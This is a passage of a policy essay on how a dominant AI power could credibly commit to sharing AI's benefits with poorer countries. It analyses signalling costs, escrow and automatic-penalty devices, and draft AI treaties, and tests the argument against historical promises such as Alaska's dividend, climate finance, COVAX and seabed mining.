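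A promise to pay is easier to secure than a promise of restraint in two respects. A much smaller penalty could be enough to deter a holder from breaking it, because the holder would gain only the money it saved, whereas an aggressive state that broke a promise of restraint might gain control of the world. Recipients can also see at once that a payment hasn't arrived, while a rival may not find out about a secret weapon until it is too late.

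But the rivals in *Demonstrating Restraint* can start a terrible war, so reassuring them is in America's own interest and, as Patell and Guest stress, not a favour. Most countries hoping for a share of AI's gains can't threaten anything comparable, so the United States has much less reason to accept burdensome limits on itself for their sake. These countries also depend on the United States not to trample other states, since a state that could do that could also take back their chips and money.

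### Signals that cost something

Anyone can make a promise, so governments often look for evidence that would be costly to fake. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, which differ in when the state making the promise bears them and whether its later behaviour affects them.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
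| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops to show resolve |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit with a third party |

Patell and Guest show why sunk costs fail here, though they might seem the most convincing signal because the state has really spent the money. Suppose a war would cost the United States 10, and an aggressive American government would gain 50 by trampling its rival. A restrained government would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and could also trample the rival later. The aggressive government would therefore pay for any signal that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it.

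Installment costs fail for the same reason. A holder that planned to stop sharing once it was strong enough would still open aid offices, train local staff and make the early payments on time if doing so persuaded other countries to give up their own AI programmes. Its spending would help people, but it wouldn't show what the holder would do later.

Tying hands can work without revealing who is aggressive, as long as the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain, which in the example means 50 or more. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments might no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because leading a world that admires America may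 be more attractive than ruling one that hates it.

Reputation could do more to enforce a promise to pay, since a state gains less by breaking it. A rich country might well prefer keeping its good name to saving $50 billion a year. But voters could reward a government for saving the money, and donor governments cut aid sharply in 2025 despite the damage to their reputations.

Patell and Guest suggest several measures the United States could start on soon. It could hold regular talks with rivals and appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Patell and Guest doubt any one measure would be enough, but a rival might find several together reassuring.

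Some of the methods that make other promises between states harder to break could be adapted for payments that share the benefits of AI. The US Congress could put the promise into law, approve money several years ahead and require a public vote before anyone could cancel the payments. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, and the recipients would have time to object and make other plans.

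### Removing the option altogether

A state could also try to make itself unable to do what its rivals fear, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". The United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed to trample a rival, or AI that had them but would refuse to use them even if its operators asked. If rivals could be certain of this, they would not need to fear a change of president.

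Patell and Guest see serious difficulties. Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to inspect the known systems and check that no secret ones existed, which could mean tracking most of the computing power in the United States. Even a harmless-looking system might help invent ordinary technologies that the military could use. And since AI helps build its successors, each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. A restriction that strong might itself be dangerous, because people could no longer correct a mistake in the AI's goals, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad goals.

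A holder can't easily make it impossible to withhold future payments. It is much simpler to share benefits in advance. If the holder transfers a large fund to an independent owner outside its reach, or publishes a model's weights, a future government can't withhold them. But large gifts that can't be revoked also transfer power. And the holder would have to give before it had the full gains from AI, without knowing how large they would be.

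### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also explore three devices they consider speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't say it should.

An *escrow* is a deposit held by an independent third party. The United States would lose the deposit if it broke its promise, and would otherwise keep it or get it back. A fixed return date would give the United States a reason to wait until after that date to attack. So Patell and Guest suggest that it keep a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

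A deposit has to be worth at least as much to the holder as breaking the promise. Suppose a holder has promised $50 billion a year and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Stopping for good would save it the equivalent of $500 billion today. If it had no goodwill, the deposit would have to match the full value of the promise, so it could give the recipients the money instead. If it valued the recipients' gain at $30 billion a year, a deposit of $200 billion would be enough. Deposits are therefore most useful when a holder has considerable goodwill, but somewhat less than it would need to keep the promise without one.

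A deposit that is large today may be too small after AI has multiplied the holder's income, particularly if the holder has promised a share of its profits. Patell and Guest suggest adding to it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips lose value because newer models soon make them obsolete. A holder that meant to default could first stop sending replacements, and it could make the old ones useless if it controlled their operating licences.

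A powerful holder might also take its deposit back by force. The host could threaten to destroy the deposit at the first sign of trouble, so that an aggressor would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. The threat may help prevent a war, but it is less useful for collecting money, because recipients get nothing from destroyed chips and a small host country might hesitate to provoke the United States over another country's missed payment.

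*Active shields* are weapons that can be used only for defence. One example would be a missile that disabled itself when it entered a rival's airspace. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the rest of the arsenal wasn't enough for an attack. A more ambitious weapon could fire only after an enemy had attacked. It would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though both sides would have reasons to deceive it. Such weapons might protect what recipients already had, but nothing similar could make a state pay its debts.

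*Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets if it broke its promise. For instance, a switch might cut power to important military data centres when sensors detected that the United States had struck first. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

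An automatic penalty would be easier to design for a missed payment than for an attack, since a bank transfer is much easier to verify. Recipient countries that host the holder's data centres could issue permits that expire every year unless the money has arrived. The penalty would then take effect without anyone needing the courage to impose it. But the holder could build its next data centres at home, just as Patell and Guest warn that a state might train new AI systems outside the lock's reach.

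Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be difficult in the hardest case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and will want to trample them, though they think it might be achievable with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. Real governments would be less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that America will get it, that America would abuse it, or that it would last. Fairly modest measures might then reassure a rival enough to keep it from starting a war.

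That more hopeful conclusion applies only partly here, because a recipient needs the money to arrive, while a doubtful rival only has to stay calm. Uncertainty could also give the holder a reason to keep paying its customers and allies, since a government that isn't sure how long its lead will last may need them again later.

### What the draft treaties would require

Existing draft treaties on advanced AI mostly aim to prevent a catastrophe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ computing operations to build and regulate those above 10²¹. Its article on benefits contains no numbers. Each state only "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, so a government could attend meetings for years, pay nothing, and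 still argue that it had complied.

Only states could complain under Miotti's draft, and they would have to settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A laid-off worker in Bolivia would have to persuade the Bolivian government to take up her case, and Bolivia would then have to persuade the United States. Any state could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

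This exit clause resembles one in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest existing agreement to what it proposes for AI. START was to run for 15 years before a possible extension, but the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it. In arms control, an exit clause is fairly safe for both sides, because if one side leaves and builds missiles, the other can too. But if a donor leaves a treaty on benefits, the recipients have no payments of their own to stop in response.

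Hausenloy and his co-authors would go further than Miotti's draft and give one international body a monopoly on developing advanced AI. They want benefits shared "equitably" among member states through a mechanism that the members would still have to create. That leaves much undecided, including whether countries or people should get equal shares, a question Dennis and colleagues also raise. If the body divided $100 billion equally among 190 countries, India would get about $500 million, compared with about $18 billion if the money were divided by population.

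*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition with the United States and China as the first members of its Executive Council. Either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body, and other countries could join the Council's discussions only if invited. The preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. Council members would have to fund the coalition's regular budget, on a scale they set themselves, but that money is for running the coalition.

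Under the same proposal, world leaders might refuse to lift the restrictions on AI until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. This could give recipients more security, because countries could insist on working arrangements for sharing the gains before anyone built the technology that would make a holder dominant. That security would depend largely on who decided whether the arrangements were good enough, and under the draft the Council determines overall policy.

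Existing international texts are no stricter about money. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, which isn't a treaty, asked for proposals on voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. It also recognised open AI models as tools that societies could use for their own priorities, but *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that no AI system has yet met the formal standard for a digital public good. The AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 produced declarations that don't oblige anyone to pay, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

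Individual governments have made promises too. China's Global AI Governance Initiative names shared benefits as a basic principle. An American-led partnership announced in 2024 was more specific, promising $100 million for AI in developing countries, which is less than a thousandth of what donor governments gave in aid in 2025. Many countries have had no part in writing such texts. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, and only the G7 countries had joined all seven.

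*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that many international agreements on sharing benefits look more like deals than gifts. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that let foreign researchers use their plants and other genetic resources can ask for a share of the resulting benefits. They have something to offer because a drug company can't study a rare plant it isn't allowed to collect. AI developers need some things from other countries, including chips, electricity and data, but few of the poorest countries supply much of these.

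## What happened to earlier promises made to weaker parties

The payment rule predicts that a holder with modest goodwill will often break its promise to recipients who have little to withhold. Five earlier promises are a rough test of this prediction. The recipients' power ranged from that of Alaskans, who can vote against politicians who cut their oil dividend, to that of poor countries waiting for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, which could do almost nothing when the doses failed to arrive.

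### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters, expecting large oil revenues, amended the state constitution to save some of the money. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income goes into the Permanent Fund, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. The legislature later decided to pay residents a dividend from the fund's investment income. The first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out in 1982.

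Under state law, officials add up the fund's net income over the past five years, take 21% of the total, and divide half of that among eligible residents. Residents therefore share about half of an average year's income. The legislature followed this formula for more than three decades.

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Alaska's legislature again approved the full amount for dividends, an estimated $1.362 billion. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half, leaving $695.65 million. Each resident received $1,022, compared with $2,072 the year before. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they never held one. Walker called the cut "by far" his most difficult decision as governor and said it was necessary to protect future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

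A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the dividend to be paid automatically, without the governor being able to veto it. They lost in the Alaska Supreme Court in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The court held that the constitution reserves the money paid into the fund but not the income the fund earns. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding" like any other programme, and the governor can veto it, whatever amount the formula produces.

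Dividends since then have ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Fortune (2025) reported that the legislature set the 2025 dividend at $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800. Adjusted for inflation, that dividend was the smallest ever, according to the Juneau Independent (2026). Residents got $1,200 in 2026, including $200 of energy relief that the state could afford because war with Iran had raised oil prices. *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by an advocate of full dividends, puts the 2026 formula amount at roughly $3,900 and the total shortfall at about $1.8 billion.

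Alaskans have tried to use their votes to protect the dividend. Its size has dominated every legislative session since 2016, according to the Juneau Empire. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators still passed smaller ones. The same voters also want schools and roads and pay no state income tax, so many of them would dislike spending cuts or a new income tax too. A politician who reduces the dividend loses only some of the disappointed recipients' votes, so L in the payment rule is smaller than one would expect from their number.

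But Alaska has not abolished the dividend, and someone eligible every year since 1982 would have collected about $55,000 by 2026. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that Walker, who is running for governor again, wants to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000. Years of underpayment have made that offer look generous, since it equals more than eight years of dividends at the 2026 level but less than three under the formula.

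The constitution has protected the principal better than the law has protected the dividend, because politicians would need voters' permission to spend the principal but can shrink the dividend by passing a budget.

### The $100 billion climate promise

At the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009, rich countries committed to "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. In return, they wanted poorer countries to take meaningful action on their own emissions and to be open about it. The money could be public or private. No country accepted a particular share, and the agreement didn't define what would count toward the total.

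Poorer countries had no court in which to claim the money. They could embarrass the donors at each year's summit and hold up the next agreement. Large emitters such as India could also threaten to do less about their own emissions. A small island state could not make that threat credibly, because its emissions hardly matter and it would be among the first places to flood.

By the OECD's count, which most donor governments use, rich countries provided or mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. They fell about $27 billion short over those two years combined, then passed the target in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The target was not adjusted for inflation. American prices rose by more than a third between 2009 and 2022, so the 2022 figure was worth only about $85 billion in 2009 money.

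The donors' critics dispute how much of this was help. Loans made up more than two-thirds of the public money in 2022, and the OECD counts a loan at its full value even though the borrower has to repay it. Suppose a country borrows $100 million on terms that save it $30 million compared with a commercial loan. The official total rises by $100 million, but the gift is worth $30 million. Oxfam, the aid charity, adjusted for this, reduced the credit for projects only partly about climate, and estimated the true value in 2022 at between $28 billion and $35 billion. In 2015 India's finance ministry disputed an earlier OECD figure of $62 billion for 2014 and found only $2.2 billion credible, the amount that special climate funds had paid out.

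Each of these counts is defensible, because the governments at Copenhagen had never agreed on a definition. A donor accused of falling short could point to a different total, which made the promise hard to enforce even by public embarrassment.

The donors eventually raised the official figure of $100 billion, although the recipients had little power over them. The donors may have valued the result for its own sake, because a tonne of carbon dioxide saved in Kenya slows warming in Germany too. Lending also made the promise cheaper to keep than it looked. In the payment rule's terms, A was fairly large and T was much less than $100 billion.

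In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead". Poorer countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and an Indian delegate called the outcome an optical illusion. Much of the public money comes from aid budgets, which donors have since cut sharply.

### COVAX and the queue for vaccines

COVAX was a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. The World Health Organization (WHO) and two international vaccine funds, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Richer countries could buy doses through the scheme, and donors would pay for the doses that went to 92 poorer countries. COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

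The poorer countries had no contract with the rich governments that had endorsed COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines. COVAX had contracts with manufacturers, but its money came in slowly, and rich governments had already placed large orders. By December 2020, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, countries with 14% of the world's people had bought 53% of the most promising vaccines. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population five times over.

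The first donor-funded COVAX doses for a poorer country reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. A month later, as a severe wave of infections began, India held back most vaccine exports. The Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main early supplier, didn't resume deliveries to the scheme until November. COVAX had a valid contract with the company, but it was little use when the Indian government wanted the doses at home.

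In September 2021 COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses. It shipped its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, so less than half of the originally planned amount had gone out on time. In December 2021 alone, according to UNICEF, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses donated by rich countries, mostly because they were close to expiring. The WHO had wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, and 92 of its 194 members missed the target. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, about two years behind the original plan.

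India was one of the 92 poorer economies that COVAX was meant to supply. It got doses sooner than most of the others because it had a vaccine factory on its territory and could block exports. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of physical control mattering more than an agreement.

### Minerals from the deep sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 contained one of the most ambitious sharing promises that states have ever negotiated. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, to be "the common heritage of mankind". A new body, the International Seabed Authority, would manage them and share the proceeds fairly, with special attention to poorer countries. Under the original terms, a mining company had to:

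- pay the Authority $1 million a year, plus a charge on its output or its profits;
- survey two sites of equal value and leave one for the Authority or a developing country;
- sell its technology, on fair commercial terms, to a mining company that the Authority itself would run.

Member states would help to finance the Authority's first mine. Limits on production would protect countries that dug up the same metals on land.

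Poorer countries had enough votes to write these rules, but the industrial countries had the capital and ships needed for mining. The United States voted against the convention and did not sign it, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified, enough to bring the convention into force, but almost all of them were developing countries. The mining system they were about to control had very little money and hardly any miners.

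Governments adopted a second agreement in 1994 to bring in the industrial countries, and it removed much of what those countries had objected to. Companies no longer had to sell their technology to the Authority, and member states no longer had to finance its mine. The agreement dropped the production limits and replaced the exact charges with a principle that payments should be fair to both sides. Groups of states with large economic interests could now block decisions in the Authority's council. The agreement kept the reserved sites for poorer countries and the general duty to share the proceeds.

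Most industrial countries then joined the convention. The United States had won many of the changes it wanted and signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it or the convention, so neither binds the country. The stronger states got the weaker ones to rewrite the 1982 promise before any payment was due, so no one had to break it. The poorer countries may still have been right to accept a smaller share, because the industry might develop under the new terms and would not have under the old ones.

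The Authority has had no mining revenue to share, however generous its members might have been, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. High costs, uncertain metal prices and environmental concerns have held the industry back. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority's members ended their 2026 session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

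The United States may not wait for them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine international waters under American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announced that it would apply through its American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, still hold exploration contracts from the Authority for sites that earlier companies had set aside for developing countries. When the Authority began investigating whether its contractors had broken their obligations, these two subsidiaries took it to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the interim orders of July 2026 as the first from the law-of-the-sea tribunal's seabed chamber in a dispute of this kind. The chamber has not yet decided the main question. The Authority's council extended a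 disputed exploration contract at its meeting that month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

The American agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, has certified the company's exploration application, an early step towards a licence. Conservation groups are challenging the certification because the agency did not publish the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected a decision on its licence and its mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

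American law would not require the company to pay the Authority anything. A 1980 statute created a levy on seabed minerals and a trust fund to hold the money for eventual international sharing, but the levy lapsed in 1990 before anyone had mined. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States still has to prevent pollution from seabed mining, because such duties bind even countries outside the convention. Mathlouthi treats those duties as separate from the bargain over who gets the minerals, so the argument would help poorer countries protect the sea but would not get them a share of the revenue.

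### Virus samples in return for vaccines

After COVAX, poorer countries wanted a claim on vaccines that didn't depend on donors, and they could offer samples or genetic data from new viruses in return. Drug companies need these to develop tests and vaccines, and the country where an outbreak begins may be the only source for a while.

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Four years of negotiation produced a framework under which flu vaccine makers sign contracts promising the WHO part of their production in a pandemic. Companies that use the WHO's flu network together contribute about $28 million a year. The framework covers only influenza, so it supplied no vaccine against COVID-19, and vaccine makers have not yet had to keep their promise of doses in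 a pandemic.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025 and the WHO describes as legally binding, would extend the idea to other diseases. Countries would share samples and genetic data quickly. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as they are produced, at least half of it free. The details are left to an annex, which governments must adopt before they can begin signing the agreement.

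Governments have not finished the annex, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union then presented rival designs. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a company that uses them starts to owe something. More than 80 states had submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and governments still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate with each company.

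Talks in September 2026 narrowed some differences without settling them, according to Ramakrishnan's report for the advocacy group Third World Network, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November the governments restated their aim of finishing in time for the WHO's assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

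The argument about contracts matters because a country can't bargain by withholding a sample it has already shared. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and within days vaccine developers were at work on it, with no further need of the original sample. The virus also soon reached rich countries, which could then collect their own samples. A country that holds out during an outbreak may delay a vaccine that its own people need. Countries therefore have good reason to want signed contracts before the next pandemic starts.

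Even then, some manufacturers might not sign. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026 and has not taken part in finishing the annex.

### Comparing the five promises

| Promise | What recipients could do if it failed | What they have received | Does enforcement power explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska: a dividend set by formula, about $3,900 in 2026 | Vote out politicians; sue, though they lost | $1,200 in 2026, and a payment every year since 1982 | Not the amount; perhaps the survival of the dividend |
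| Climate finance: $100 billion a year by 2020 | Embarrass donors; hold up later agreements | $83.3 billion in 2020 and $115.9 billion in 2022, largely as loans | Partly: it came late, but donors under little threat did reach the official figure |
| COVAX: 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Almost nothing | Less than half on time, nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 | Yes |
| Seabed mining: technology and a share of the proceeds | Outvote industrial states, but not make them join | No proceeds, and a weaker promise since 1994 | It explains the rewriting; the lack of mining explains the lack of money |
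| Pandemic Agreement: a target of 20% of vaccines and other products | Withhold samples and data, for a time | Nothing yet, because the annex is unfinished | Too early to tell |

A simple version of the prediction fails. By the relevant date, poorer countries had received 83% of the promised climate money and a little under half of the promised vaccine doses. In 2026, Alaskans, who can remove their governor, got less than a third of the dividend due under the formula. These percentages are not really comparable, because a dollar of climate lending is worth much less than a dollar of dividend. But even with a generous allowance for that, Alaska gives little support to the idea that voters can enforce an exact sum.

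COVAX and Indonesia's success with its flu samples fit much better. So does the 1994 seabed agreement, in which states that could do without the deal got better terms from states that needed it. The Pandemic Agreement fits only in that countries with something to withhold have obtained an offer. Voters may also be better at stopping a promised payment from being abolished than at stopping it from being cut, which would explain why Alaska's dividend has survived but shrunk. However, this is a new hypothesis drawn from the Alaskan case, so that case can't also be used to test it.

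Shortage only partly explains why COVAX fell short. Nobody could have filled every order in early 2021, so someone had to wait, but that doesn't explain why poor countries were the ones waiting. By the end of that year people around the world had received roughly 9 billion doses, and the 2 billion COVAX had planned to deliver would have been less than a quarter of them. In the seabed case, by contrast, shortage explains nearly all of the missing money.

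Domestic politics had some influence on most of these promises. Alaskan legislators had a budget to balance, the US Senate never approved the seabed treaty, and India's government faced a frightened public. When the recipients are foreigners, this is largely compatible with the explanation that keeping a promise depends on the recipients' power to enforce it, since politicians put their own voters first partly because foreigners can't vote. Domestic politics is a competing explanation in Alaska, where voters were on both sides of the question.

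Vague wording clearly helped the climate donors, who could argue for years about what counted. But exact promises were broken too. Alaska's legislators pay less than the state's formula requires, and COVAX missed a numerical target. The vagueness of the climate promise may also have resulted from the recipients' weakness, because with more bargaining power they could have insisted on a definition in 2009.

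Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the recipients' power, the size of the promise, the wording and the supply, which all differ from case to case. The cases aren't a random sample either, because people remember and document promises that led to disputes more than promises kept quietly for decades. Judging how much power recipients had is also partly a matter of opinion, and knowing that the money arrived can lead a researcher to overestimate it. Powerful recipients may seem to do badly because they win larger promises, as Alaskans did, and larger promises are harder to keep. Finally, some people without leverage were never promised anything, and nobody can count those cases.

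The promisers in all five cases faced some check on their power. Alaska's governor had to defend his veto in court, vaccine makers needed regulators' approval, and the American seabed agency is being sued over its paperwork. Donor governments knew they would meet the same poorer countries at the next summit. These promisers fell short even though they had much less freedom than a dominant holder of AI would have. But they also faced shortages of money or vaccine, and a holder made enormously rich by AI might not.

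## How much power recipients need, and what it costs

Poorer countries got their COVID-19 vaccines late and lost some of their seabed rights before anyone had mined. If promises about AI go the same way, recipients will need some power of their own. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A holder keeps an expensive promise only if breaking it would cost even more.
2. Advanced AI may remove the costs that restrain holders today, because they will no longer need other people's work, custom or consent.
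3. Recipients can't count on anyone else to punish the holder for them.

Recipients are therefore secure only if they keep some power that the holder can't take away. "Secure" here means the money would arrive even if the holder would rather keep it. People can receive money for years without being secure, as many aid recipients did until 2025.

People who trust goodwill reject the argument's first premise. The payment rule partly supports them, because a holder that values the recipients' gain as highly as its own money will pay no matter how weak they are. Few holders are likely to value that gain so highly when they have promised a tenth of their profits, but many might when they have promised a thousandth, and with enough abundance a thousandth could be plenty to live on. So the argument is strongest for large promises.

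Scott Alexander rejects the second premise because he expects money and law to survive the transition to advanced AI. Lawyers who draft windfall contracts reject the third because they expect a court or a distributor to act for the recipients. Their expectation is more plausible for an American, whose legislature can tax the firm, than for a Kenyan, who would have to rely on foreign judges.

Even if all three premises are true, power may not be enough to protect recipients' share of the benefits. Alaskans could vote out their governor, but they still lost most of the dividend set by the formula.

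### Collecting a debt and steering the technology

Recipients could have enough power over a holder to collect what it owes them without having any say over which AI systems it builds. Similarly, a mortgage lender can take the house if the borrower stops paying, but it can't choose the furniture. Conversely, a member of an international safety board might be able to stop a new model without having any claim to the profits.

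Holders would probably grant the power to collect more readily, since they lose nothing by it as long as they pay. But the holder's decisions about AI can destroy the recipients' means of collecting. If a country's leverage comes from the chips it makes, and the holder's next model designs a factory that can replace that supply, the country loses its leverage through a decision it had no part in. Banks face a smaller version of this problem, so mortgages usually forbid the borrower to demolish the house that secures the loan.

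### Seeing the accounts and going to court

The right to inspect the holder's accounts is the least that recipients could ask for. With it, they could see how much the holder owes and notice early if the holder began to hide profits. But a firm that uses its best model itself instead of selling it may grow much more powerful without reporting much profit, and its accounts wouldn't show this. Recipients who find a missed payment would also still need some way to collect it.

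Standing to sue would let recipients ask a judge for the money. Since 1999, English law has allowed people to enforce a contract they didn't sign if it was meant to benefit them and identifies them, at least as a group. A Windfall Clause could name the residents of the world's poorest countries, who could then sue if the distributor was too timid to. Companies often exclude this right from their contracts, so recipients would have to check that the clause kept it.

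A lawsuit is little help to recipients when the holder's own government has ordered it to stop supplying them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the company was obeying the law.

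### Seizing what the holder keeps abroad

Recipients wouldn't need the holder's home courts if they could seize property it kept abroad. An investment fund, NML Capital, tried this against Argentina, which had defaulted on its bonds in 2001. In October 2012 the fund persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, the *Libertad*. An international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it that December because warships are immune from seizure.

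The fund did better in New York, where a judge barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid NML. Argentina refused and defaulted again in 2014. It settled in 2016 for about $2.4 billion because a new government wanted to borrow abroad again, which was hard to do without a settlement. A holder of advanced AI that needed no lenders could have held out indefinitely.

Data centres would be more useful to seize than a ship. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht proposes that countries offer American developers sites and electricity in return for access to the AI that runs there. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Unlike money in escrow, a data centre earns its owner an income while it serves as security, so the owner gives up little by leaving it there.

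The host country has power over the holder only as long as the holder needs the data center there. If most of the holder's computing is at home, it can do without the rest. It may also be able to erase the models and lock the chips remotely, which would leave the host unable to use either.

### Payment before delivery

Recipients who have something to supply can ask for payment first, and then they don't have to trust the holder. If the holder doesn't trust them either, they can exchange in stages. A country that delivers $100 billion worth of chips to a holder before being paid could lose the full $100 billion. If it delivers them in ten equal lots and waits for payment after each, it can lose at most $10 billion.

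Staging works poorly when both sides know which lot is the last. The holder has no reason to pay for the tenth lot, so the country won't deliver it. The holder then has no reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning can rule out every earlier lot. An open-ended trade avoids this, as does a small final lot. Stages also have to be shorter the faster power shifts. If stages last a year and the holder stops needing foreign chips halfway through one, the country loses whatever it has delivered since the last payment.

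Most people who might receive a share of AI's gains have nothing to deliver in stages. A pensioner in Bolivia, for example, can only ask for the money early, before the holder has made most of it.

### What the Dutch got from ASML

Some countries without frontier AI supply things that AI developers can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips themselves. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* recommends that Europe seek security by being indispensable rather than by trying to make everything itself.

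In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling China an older but still valuable type of ASML machine. The Dutch trade minister said that "the Americans need us too". The Dutch introduced controls in June 2023. That October, the United States extended its rules to less advanced ASML machines, and the Dutch later changed their controls to match.

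No former American official cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. They held back mainly to protect their alliances, and many later thought they should have pushed harder. The Netherlands could have hurt the United States by halting deliveries of ASML's machines, but that would have wrecked ASML too. The light source in every EUV machine comes from San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over foreign products made with American technology.

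Dylan concludes that a smaller state has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

- It controls something the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing that thing would hurt the leading power more than it hurt the smaller state.
- The smaller state could survive the retaliation, at least for a while.

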